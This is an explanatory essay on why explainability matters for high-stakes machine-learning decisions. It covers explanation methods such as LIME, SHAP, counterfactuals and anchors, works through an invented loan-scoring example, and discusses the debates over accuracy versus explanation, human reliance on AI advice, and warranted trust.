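# Why explainability matters for high-stakes AI: trust, calibrated belief, correctability and actionability

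## What an explanation of a machine-learning system is, and who asks for one

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to give people an understandable account of why a machine-learning system produced a particular output, or why it behaves as it does in general. Demand for such accounts is strongest where banks, employers, hospitals and courts use these systems to make decisions about people. People who ask for an explanation often want different things from it. An applicant refused a loan might want to know whether the bank made a mistake, or might accept the refusal and want to know what to change before applying again, and a good answer to one question can be useless for the other.

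### Models, opacity and interpretability

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples, whereas an ordinary program consists of rules that somebody wrote. For lending, the examples would be past loans, each with the borrower's details and a record of whether they repaid. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the function (its weights) until the outputs match the records closely enough. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for decisions about people, in which the model takes one number for each property of a person, such as age or income, and returns a score or a probability. Comparing the score with a threshold then gives a yes or a no.

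A decision is high-stakes if an error would cause a person serious harm that is hard to undo, such as the loss of credit, work, health or liberty. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, and the decision-maker is the person or organisation that uses the model's output to make it.

A machine-learning system is opaque when people can see its computations and still cannot tell why it gave a particular output. This is different from secrecy, so a bank that published its secret model would not make it less opaque. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that anyone with access to a neural network can print all of its weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input), but that for all but the most trivial problems the printout is too long and obscure to be useful. Even a small network can have too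 many weights for a person to interpret. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs, and it had 941 weights.

One response is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its working directly. Under the strict test in Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a person should be able to take the input and the model's weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Short decision trees and points-based scoring systems can pass. A model's type doesn't guarantee that it passes, though, since a linear formula with thousands of terms fails just as a neural network does. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls interpretability crucial for high-stakes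 decisions. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a reason for building its credit models with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

The other response keeps the opaque model and adds a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Most of the XAI literature concerns methods of this sort. (Some writers reserve "interpretability" for the first approach and "explainability" for the second, but as Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, many use the words interchangeably.)

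### A loan refusal

Take an invented bank that scores applicants with an invented formula, with money in thousands of euros:

score = −3 + 0.08 × income + 0.10 × (−debt) + 0.5 × years in the job

The bank lends if the score is 0 or more. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 15 and 1 year in the job scores −3 + 3.2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −0.8, so the bank refuses the loan. Nobody would need a post hoc method to explain a formula this short, but its shortness lets anyone check by hand what each method returns.

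### How the main kinds of explanation work

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. A popular way of doing this is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The method starts from the case in question and makes many altered copies of it, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs each copy through the model and records the output. Then it fits a simple linear formula to these results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original, and the coefficients of that formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

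L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the opaque model, L measures how badly g imitates f, π makes nearby copies count for more, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Because LIME needs only the model's answers, it works on any model. On a 2016 laptop it took under three seconds to explain one output of a 1,000-tree model from 5,000 altered copies. The resulting formula is supposed to hold only near the case it explains. Even there it may fit badly, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, if the model's behaviour is far from linear close to the case.

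Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit by a different rule. Imagine starting from a reference person and switching the inputs, one at a time, to the applicant's values, noting how much the output moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order of the switches, so the method averages over every possible order. For M inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

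where the sum runs over all sets S of the other inputs, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on this formula. In their version f(S) is the model's expected output given the inputs in S, so that the average over a population plays the part of the reference person. They also showed that, among explanations that simply add up one number per input, only Shapley values meet three conditions at once: the shares sum exactly to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so as to make that input matter more. The exact calculation grows very fast (the number of sets doubles with each added input), so in practice software approximates it.

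For a linear formula with independent inputs, the calculation simplifies to multiplying each input's weight by its distance from the reference value. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with a reference applicant who has an income of 50, a debt of 10 and 3 years in the job, and scores 1.5.

| Input | Applicant | Reference | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | 0.08 | −0.8 |
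| Debt | 15 | 10 | −0.10 | −0.5 |
| Years in the job | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Score | −0.8 | 1.5 | | −2.3 in total |

The order in which the inputs are switched doesn't matter here, because each input adds its part regardless of the others. It would matter if the bank also subtracted 0.6 whenever income was below 45 and debt was above 12. Whichever of those two inputs was switched second would then trigger the penalty, and averaging over the orders would attribute 0.3 to each.

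The attributions depend on the choice of reference as well as on the model. If the reference applicant had also been in the job for 1 year, the attribution for job tenure would be zero, even though the bank's formula would be the same.

A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs would have had to differ for the output to change. The standard illustration, from Wachter and colleagues, is a bank that refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have lent to the same person on £45,000. To find such a statement, a computer holds the model's weights fixed and searches for the altered input x′ that minimises

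λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x describes the actual person and y′ is the output they wanted. The first term penalises distance from that output, the second penalises distance from the person's real circumstances, and the search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The counterfactuals depend heavily on d, the measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues looked for changes to students' inputs that would bring their law-school network's predicted grade to the average. A plain squared distance gave some impossible results. For one student with a previous grade average of 2.7 and an entrance-exam score of 18.3, the nearest solution was a grade average of 8.4. After they rescaled each input by how much it varies among students, the solution became a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1, which is possible. They recommend dividing each change by the input's median absolute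 deviation, a measure of its typical spread, and then adding up the results. This tends to yield counterfactuals that alter only a few inputs.

The invented applicant is 0.8 short. Raising income by 10 would close the gap, since 10 × 0.08 = 0.8, and so would lowering debt by 8 or spending another 1.6 years in the job. If incomes among the bank's applicants typically vary by 10 and debts by 4, the income change has length 1 and the debt change has length 2, so a search for the smallest change would return the income change first. Job tenure has the largest of the three attributions, yet the applicant could get the loan without changing it, so it would be a mistake to read the attributions as a list of things to fix. The income and debt counterfactuals follow from the formula, which contains no information about whether a person can raise their income while everything else stays the same.

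Unlike counterfactuals, rules state what is enough to keep the output the same. The best-known kind is the "anchor", which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016). An anchor is an if-then rule that, with high probability, keeps a prediction the same whatever the other inputs are. For a model that predicts whether somebody earns more than $50,000, one anchor was that a person with no education beyond high school almost always gets the answer "no". The algorithm builds a rule one condition at a time. At each step it samples cases that satisfy the rule so far and measures the rule's precision, which is how often the model gives those cases the same output as the original case. A rule's coverage is the share of cases to which it applies. The 2016 version looked for the shortest rule with enough precision. *MAnchors* (2025) states the aim as finding the rule with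 the widest coverage among those that reach a set precision with a set probability.

For the loan, a candidate anchor is "income of 40 or less and at most 1 year in the job". Such an applicant can get the loan only with a debt of 7 or less, so if 95 in 100 of them owe more than that, the anchor predicts refusal with a precision of at least 95 per cent. Because an anchor allows a few exceptions, two anchors can cover the same case and predict opposite outcomes. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports finding such pairs in all three data sets searched, which concern income, reoffending and loans.

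LIME, Shapley values, counterfactuals and anchors can all explain a model using only its inputs and outputs. Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside the model. A researcher might run many texts through a network, record the activations at one layer, and train a second network (a sparse autoencoder) to rebuild those activations from a long list of candidate features, with only a few active at a time. The texts that activate a feature suggest what it represents. Circuit tracing then follows how parts of the network affect one another to produce an output. The researcher can test a suspected route by changing an activation along it and checking whether the output changes. This work requires full access to the model and considerable expertise. Dhar and colleagues, who match methods to audiences, list developers as the only group that sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing suit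 best.

A language model can also produce an explanation by writing one. A bank employee could give the model a loan file, ask for a recommendation, and read that the applicant has not been in the job for long. If the model writes its reasons after the recommendation, they cannot have contributed to it. If it writes out its steps first (a "chain of thought"), they can contribute, because the model computes each new word from the text so far. But the steps may still leave out things that affected the recommendation. Lipton raised a similar concern before today's chatbots, about a system in which one model chose actions in a game and a second learned to imitate explanations given by human players. Lipton warned that the second model's explanations might sound plausible without faithfully describing the first model's decisions.

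An explanation is faithful to the degree that it is true of what the system computed. Faithfulness is an open question for every post hoc method and has to be tested separately. Günther and colleagues add that even a correct output from SHAP or a counterfactual search often supports fewer conclusions than a lay reader would draw from it.

### Who asks, and what for

The developer wants to find out what is wrong with the model. At the invented bank, the developer might ask whether the heavy weight on job tenure reflects how people repay or some quirk of the old records. In practice, developers have been the main users of explanations. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, a commentary by Jessica Newman, cites a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explanation methods. Most used them internally, as "sanity checks" for their own engineers. Explanations failed to reach end users for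 several reasons, including privacy risks and, above all, the organisations' uncertainty about what the explanations were supposed to achieve.

A decision-maker, such as a loan officer or a doctor, must decide whether to act on a system's output. These people tend to know their subject well but very little about the technology. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor whose system predicts that a patient has flu. The screen shows that sneezing and headache count for the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor can compare these reasons with medical knowledge and accept or reject the prediction.

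Wachter and colleagues propose three aims for explanations given to the person a decision affects: to help them understand why the decision was made, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what would bring a better result next time. They argue that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic.

Regulators want explanations so that they can check the decision-maker. According to *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), financial supervisors want evidence that a model's outputs are appropriate, that the firm complies with the rules on models, that discrimination does not go unnoticed, and that a firm can be held responsible when things go wrong. The paper also reports that authorities have no common definition of explainability, and the existing definitions tend to suit different audiences.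 American agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD defines it as enabling the people affected to understand how an outcome came about, and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority as how far a person can understand the model's workings in non-technical terms. The bank's formula would fully satisfy the American definition, but many applicants would still not understand how their outcome came about.

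Whether an explanation is good depends on who it is for. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for combining explanation methods, argues that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post hoc account automatically meets the recipient's need.

### From a list of motives to four reasons

Early AI was easier to explain. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, used rules that people had written, so a user could read the rule behind a diagnosis. Statisticians had long kept their models simple enough to read because they wanted to learn something from the coefficients. According to the *Introduction* to Christoph Molnar's textbook on explainable AI (XAI), the field took off only around 2015, with many methods that work on any model.

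The question of what the methods were for lagged behind. Lipton's 2016 paper went through the literature and found that authors praised interpretability for motives that were diverse and sometimes at odds, often without defining the word. He separated five:

- trust in the model, itself an ambiguous notion;
- causality, the hope that a model's associations will suggest what causes what;
- transferability, meaning that the model will keep working when conditions differ from those in its training data;
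- informativeness, where the model's job is to help a human who makes the decision;
- fair and ethical decision-making.

In Lipton's view, people ask for explanations when the goal that a developer trains and scores a model on, typically accuracy on test data, differs from what people care about once the model is in use. For example, an employer wants hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and legal, but can easily optimise only for productivity.

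Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, generalise that mismatch into an account of when explanation is needed. They argue that the need arises when people have formalised a problem incompletely, which they distinguish from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the error and reason with it, which they can't do for a goal that no one has managed to specify. The paper's examples of incompleteness are scientific understanding; safety, where no one can list every way a complex system might fail; and ethics, where a notion such as fairness may be too abstract to encode. It also includes objectives that stand in for the real goal, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol and ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment, and trade-offs where each goal is clear but the right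 balance between them is not. Explanation is unnecessary, they say, when errors have no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. One of their examples is sorting letters by postal code.

This account shows why a good test score can leave something important unchecked. It does not show that an explanation will do the checking, and Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves call explanations only one of the ways to make such gaps visible. For decisions about credit, work, treatment or liberty, people put forward four reasons for wanting one:

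- Trust: an explanation should lead people to accept and use a system, ideally only if the system deserves it.
- Calibrated belief: it should bring a person's confidence in a particular output into line with the chance that the output is right.
- Correctability: it should let somebody find an error, in the model or in a single decision, and put it right.
- Actionability: it should enable a particular person to work out what they can do next.

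The first two are easy to confuse because the word "trust" covers both. Lipton noted that a person deciding whether to hand control to a model might care about how often it is right and also "for which examples it is right". A loan officer can trust the bank's formula in general and still need to know that it does badly with, say, people who have just changed careers.

Correctability differs from actionability in allowing that the original decision was wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestability, which aims to change a past one. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), a person who seeks recourse assumes the model's decision is correct. A rejected loan applicant who owes €15,000 can use the information that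 owing €8,000 less would have been enough to get the loan. If the applicant owes only €5,000 and the bank wrongly recorded €15,000, the applicant needs to know which figure the bank used, because the correct one would have given a score of 0.2 and secured the loan.

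## Whether proven accuracy makes explanation unnecessary

Each of the four reasons assumes that an explanation gives people something a good test record does not. Several philosophers doubt this. If tests show that a system is right more often than the people who now decide, they argue, then rejecting it because nobody can explain its outputs means accepting more mistakes. The argument has four steps:

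1. A way of making decisions is justified if it gives the right result often enough, and one that does so more often is better.
2. Tests can establish how often a system is right even if nobody knows how it works.
3. When a more accurate system enters a decision process, more of the decisions come out right.
4. For many tasks the most accurate systems are opaque, so a rule that every system must be explainable would exclude them.

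If all of this is true, a general requirement of explanation makes decisions worse, and it harms people when those decisions concern health or liberty. These philosophers do not put the first step in those terms, but *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) finds it implicit in their arguments and compares it to what John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. On that view, a criminal trial is a just procedure if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. A particular verdict is justified because it came from such a trial, even though some verdicts are wrong.

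### Relying on what nobody can explain

Doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) point out in *Justifiability and AI* that researchers still do not fully understand paracetamol. Doctors have also relied on theories that turned out to be false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue made recurrence less likely, until clinical trials showed otherwise. In a 2019 essay discussed by Buijsman, Alex John London concludes that it is wrong to rank explainability above accuracy where underlying causes are poorly understood. Doing so would lead to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests for patients.

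However, the usual accuracy figure for a model falls well short of the evidence from a drug trial. A trial records what happened to the patients, whereas the accuracy figure records only how often the model's outputs matched the known answers in a set of old cases.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend the step about testing in most detail. Their position, computational reliabilism, is that a person is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, a doctor may believe that a chemotherapy dose calculated by a reliable system is right, without being able to say how the system arrived at it. Showing that a system is reliable takes more than accuracy on a test set. Developers have to check the system against known solutions and experimental data, and find out whether its results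 are artefacts of simplifications in the model. Expert judgement and the history of successful and failed implementations also count. Buijsman gives the example of a program that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test, but it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face is no guide to criminality.

This demanding notion of reliability makes the position more plausible, but it also partly concedes the need for explanation. Experts can reject the face program because its only input is a face. If a model has hundreds of inputs, they may be unable to judge whether its success rests on something sensible until they know what it rests on. Durán and Jongsma include transparency among the things that contribute to reliability, but they object to treating it as the whole answer. They argue that anyone who explains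 an opaque model with a second algorithm needs a reason to believe the second algorithm, which is also opaque. This is a serious problem for post hoc explanations, but not for interpretable models, which need no second algorithm.

Durán and Jongsma also point out that a system's reliability depends on where it is used. The cancer-treatment adviser Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. The two authors hold that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on an output, because a justified belief does not settle what to do. If a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, one doctor may put safety first by giving antibiotics at once, while another may do so by waiting for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects.

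Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that opacity is a less important problem than most people think. According to Buijsman, the paper considers three purposes that explanations might serve and argues that each can be achieved another way. First, decision-makers need justification for their beliefs, and a system's reliability provides it. Second, people can work to prevent discrimination by looking at how a system's outcomes are distributed. A bank can compare its refusal rates for men and women without examining how the model works, and several methods of reducing such gaps don't require an explanation either. Third, a doctor who disagrees with a system must reconcile the two judgements, and the paper holds that knowing which features the system considered is enough to do so.

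The answer on discrimination is good but limited. It covers only the groups that somebody thinks to compare, and the applicant does not have the bank's records. The answer on reconciliation is weaker. In the experiments Buijsman cites, showing people feature-importance scores improved their decisions little or not at all.

### The complaint of a double standard

One objection to demanding explainability from AI is that judges and doctors are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making has transparency problems. They suspect that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent a human decision-maker can be. Hill rejects the objection in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reducing it to two premises. The first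 is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

The comparison in the first of these premises depends on what counts as transparent. A person's stated reasons may not be the true causes of the decision, but others can still judge whether they are good reasons. Babic and colleagues describe how an appeals judge in the American federal courts, for example, asks only whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion are sound, and does not try to discover what really moved the trial judge. Buijsman thinks that people probably explain themselves when stakes are high because doing so improves the decisions. An opaque model that gives only a score offers no reasons to review.

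Even if algorithms and people are equally opaque, they might still call for different standards. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation. Scale seems to be one reason for a higher standard. Loan officers have different quirks, so an applicant refused by one can try another branch, whereas a single model applies the same quirks to everyone.

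The complaint does hold against anyone who demands a complete causal account of an output, since no judge or doctor could give one for their own decisions. Durán and Jongsma add that hospitals hold doctors responsible for using MRI scanners, even though the doctors could not fully explain how the scanners work.

### An accurate system and an inaccurate decision

In high-stakes settings, a system usually advises a person, who then decides. Buijsman's main reply is that the accuracy of the result can therefore differ from the accuracy of the advice. In making this reply, Buijsman accepts the argument's premise that results are what matter.

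People may ignore advice from an accurate AI. Buijsman describes a 2023 study by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They then saw the answers of an AI that was right 86 per cent of the time, and could change their own. They were right 53.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for a group without AI. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of cases.

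People may also stop thinking for themselves. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that better advice can cause this, and starts from a simple mathematical model. A recruiter can follow the machine's advice or make an effort to check it. In the model, checking always gives the right answer but has a cost C, so it is worth 1 − C. The recruiter checks only if following the advice would be right with a probability below 1 − C. Let C be 0.1. If the advice leaves the recruiter 85 per cent sure, checking is worthwhile, and the decision will be right. If it leaves the recruiter 95 per cent sure, checking is not worthwhile, and 5 per cent of such decisions will be wrong. Better advice has produced worse decisions. (Real checking is fallible, as Dell’Acqua says, but the conflict between good advice and effort remains.)

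Dell'Acqua then tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whether to interview the candidate, judging only mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey that had measured people's skills, so the right answers were known. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter either no AI advice or advice that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or almost always. The recruiters knew how accurate their advice was, and accurate decisions earned them a bonus of up to $20. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each decision, and the other 32 counted. After excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, Dell'Acqua had 5,184 decisions to analyse.

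The table adds the estimated effect of each kind of advice to the average for recruiters who had none. The score in the third column combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence in it.

| AI advice | Correct decisions | Score, from 1 to 10 | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| Right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
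| Almost always right | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua's main claim is that recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with the poorer one. The data on their decisions hardly support this. The difference is one percentage point, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (p = 0.52). Only the confidence-weighted score separates the two groups, and only barely (p between 0.05 and 0.06). The difference in time is much clearer, as recruiters with the poorer AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application. But they did not click on significantly more of the candidates' information, so even the evidence on effort is mixed.

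Decisions were no better when the advice was ten points more accurate, and this more modest finding is enough for the argument about accuracy. Even recruiters who received advice that was almost never wrong overrode it about 15 per cent of the time, which lowered their accuracy by about 15 points.

*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) concludes instead from the same figures that an employer should remove the recruiters from a simple prediction task like this one, because the 85 per cent system working alone would have beaten the recruiters it advised by more than ten points. Collins also doubts that the headline result would replicate. The two groups' instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage (the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, the poorer one "well" and "some"), so we can't tell which difference the recruiters were reacting to. There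 is some evidence that stated percentages alone have only a small effect. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues, reported by Buijsman, people agreed with a model 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did have eight practice cases with the AI, but over eight cases the better system would, on average, get less than one more right than the poorer one.

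Accuracy is lost between advice and decision, but this is not yet an argument for explanations, since Dell'Acqua did not test any. Buijsman thinks good explanations would help, mainly by making advice easier to check, but admits that in most experiments the usual explanation methods have made little difference to how well people rely on advice. Buijsman's other reason is that institutions improve by correcting their mistakes, and a mistake in reasoning is hard to challenge when nobody knows the reasoning.

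These arguments for explanation depend on outcomes. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system gives better results overall, even though people have trouble relying on it and correcting it, then outcomes give no reason to replace it with a less accurate process that people can explain. A hospital could show that the opaque system does better by comparing patient outcomes under each arrangement. Anyone who still wanted an explanation would then need a reason that does not depend on results.

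### What people are owed whatever the results

Suppose the invented bank replaces its formula with an opaque model that makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers. An applicant wants to know whether leaving a secure job for a better-paid one would spoil her chance of a mortgage. The bank can tell her that its model is right 90 per cent of the time, but that doesn't answer her question.

Several philosophers Buijsman discusses think that the bank has wronged such a person even if its decisions are excellent. Vredenburgh (2022) bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy. People should be able to represent their own interests, navigate a system of rules to reach their goals, and hold somebody to account afterwards for a mistake or unfairness. They cannot do this without knowing something about how decisions are made. Vaassen (2022) appeals to personal autonomy, arguing that people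 need explanations to keep shaping their lives according to their own goals and preferences. Lazar (2024) argues that AI systems create new relations of power and strengthen old ones, and that in a democracy power must follow proper procedures and rest on proper authority. Using power for the common good is not enough to make it legitimate, so people would be owed explanations even if a system had the best possible outcomes.

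These arguments show that decision subjects need information, but it is less clear whether they need an account of the model's reasoning. Some transparency proposals, including Buijsman's, would have an organisation publish what its system is for, what it optimises, how often it errs, what biases it has and how well human oversight works. People could then object to the whole system without knowing its inner workings. But this information would not help someone who accepts the system but believes it got one case wrong, so Buijsman still thinks explanations of individual decisions matter.

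Babic and colleagues reject the right to explanation and propose a right to justification. They distinguish motivating reasons, which moved somebody to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, an algorithm has put a patient, Tom, low in the queue for a kidney. Methods such as LIME and SHAP are meant to give Tom the motivating reason, but Babic and colleagues argue that they fail to do so. They think he is owed a moral argument that his place is defensible, given his need, his chance of surviving the operation, the claims of the other patients, and a commitment to ignore race and religion. People can make that argument even if the system is opaque. Transparency also doesn't guarantee a defensible result, and understanding an algorithm can make people trust it less. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, fully transparent algorithm for allocating organs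 that is fair in every respect except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car.

The sports car example is awkward for Babic and colleagues, because people could object to the rule only once they knew about it. If the algorithm had been opaque, an official could have sincerely justified the queue by citing need and survival, without knowing that cars counted. Statistics on outcomes would have revealed the rule only if somebody had recorded what patients drive. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that understanding a system can be a good reason to distrust it. So a justification is only as good as somebody's knowledge of what the system takes into account, though that person could be an auditor rather than Tom.

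### Whether accuracy has to be traded for interpretability

The last premise in the case against explanation is that the best systems are opaque. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies this for many high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that people should use interpretable models for such decisions instead of post hoc explanations of opaque ones. In the journal version, she calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

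Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, and it may draw on more than 130 factors. An algorithm that searches for short lists of rules produced an alternative with only three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two tools had similar error rates.

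A general reason to expect such results is that data sets often allow many different models that are about equally accurate. The larger this group of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. Rudin adds that people who can read a model notice errors in it and in the data, so the next version may be more accurate. But finding a good simple model can take a lot of computation and expert time, and a firm that sells an opaque product has little incentive to look for one.

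Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Buijsman cites four studies from 2020 to 2022, including one on public policy and one on fraud detection, and reports that they found no clear inverse relation between accuracy and measures of explainability. This doesn't mean that a simple model is always as accurate. The bank could find out for its own loans by training both kinds of model and testing them on the same past cases. Durán and Jongsma wonder whether insisting on interpretable algorithms would "defeat the purpose of having AI altogether", but it would not if the simple model turned out to be as accurate.

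The case for simple models is strongest when the data are in a table whose columns each mean something, such as income or prior offences. It fails for text and images. A single pixel means nothing, so a short formula over pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. Babic and colleagues, who favour interpretable models where developers can build them, also count genetic data and electronic health records as difficult cases. They consider the problem worst for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, because an equally good simple model may not exist.

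The trade-off between accuracy and explainability is therefore a weak reason to use opaque models in much of lending and criminal justice, but a much stronger one in reading scans. Some organisations can choose which kind of problem they have. For example, a bank that has a language model read the whole loan file, including letters, turns a problem that simple models often handle well into one that they don't.

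### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Where the best system really is opaque, Buijsman proposes changing how it is used. Under this proposal, a person must be able to explain the decision without referring to the system, even if the system helped. This counts against the most common arrangement, in which the AI recommends an answer and a person accepts or overrides it, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did.

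Three existing designs illustrate the alternative. In one, a hospital AI system suggests hypotheses and further tests that would reduce the uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis, rather than predicting the answer. The doctors then make the diagnosis from test results they understand. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, in place of the usual two radiologists, and a woman went for further tests if either found something suspicious. This arrangement saved a lot of work and detected more cancers. In the third design, a health insurer's system automatically pays claims that score high enough. An employee assesses all other claims without AI assistance, so every refused claimant can get reasons from the person who refused the claim.

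The insurer's design suits the proposal best because nobody contests a payment, and a bank could treat loan approvals the same way. The screening design suits it less well. If only the AI flagged a woman's images, nobody may be able to tell her why she has to come back, although a doctor will be able to explain the tests behind her eventual diagnosis.

The insurer's design also makes every refusal only as accurate as an unaided employee. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were right 72 per cent of the time on their own, while the better of the two imperfect systems was right 85 per cent of the time. If claims assessors are similarly less accurate than their system, the insurer relies on the less accurate of the two in exactly the cases where people lose something. Buijsman expects such designs to do better than ones in which people check an AI's answers, which is plausible given how badly people do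 that. The case for preferring the employee to an accurate system that decides alone would have to rest on what claimants are owed.

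## Trust: explanation as a reason to accept a system

Researchers often argue that AI should be explainable so that people will trust it. Doctors may ignore an accurate system if they don't trust it, and a court that uses AI wants people to accept its rulings. The usual argument is that people need to trust the system and explanations produce trust, so the system needs explanations. Both premises are doubtful, and even if they were true, the conclusion would not follow, because something else might produce trust just as well.

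### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jacovi, Miller and colleagues borrow a basic definition of trust from sociology, in which A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does. Trust in this sense is an attitude, and it requires a risk. A loan officer who relies on a model's score risks lending to somebody who will default. Distrust means refusing to accept that risk because the model might fail, which is different from having no view of the model.

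An applicant's position is less clear. Jacovi and colleagues speak of applicants trusting a credit model if they can choose whether to use it, but many applicants have no such choice. They are vulnerable to the model whether or not they accept that vulnerability. They can still refuse to accept the decision by complaining or appealing.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that people always trust a system to do something in particular, which they call a contract. One contract might be that a bank's model predicts repayment well, and another that it treats women no worse than men. A person could reasonably trust the model to fulfill one and not the other. The contract also covers a particular context, such as the hospital where doctors use the system. So the question "Do you trust the AI?" is unclear until somebody states the contract.

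A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that the trust would fall if the system got worse. Suppose a rich company builds a good model with a polished interface. A user who trusts the model because of the interface happens to be right, but the trust is unwarranted because it would survive if the company swapped in a bad model. As a real example, Jacovi and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ghassemi and others in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

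Reliance is behavior, such as accepting or rejecting a system's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person's reliance on a system may not match their trust in it. Someone may have to use a system they distrust, or may trust one highly just because it tends to agree with them. A high score on a trust questionnaire therefore doesn't show that people follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

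### Trust from other sources

A company that wants people to use its product benefits from more trust, but the people who use the product or are subject to it benefit only if the system deserves that trust. A judge who distrusts a bad bail model, for example, is protecting defendants. Jacovi and colleagues therefore revise the aim of explainable AI to include increasing people's distrust of untrustworthy systems. They acknowledge that some organisations may not care whether trust is warranted unless regulation makes them.

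Warranted trust doesn't have to come from an explanation. Babic and colleagues argue that people trust medicines mainly because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. If the public came to believe that the American drug regulator had no interest in protecting patients, its approval would no longer reassure anybody, however well scientists understood the drug. (Babic and colleagues concede that institutions can abuse this kind of trust.)

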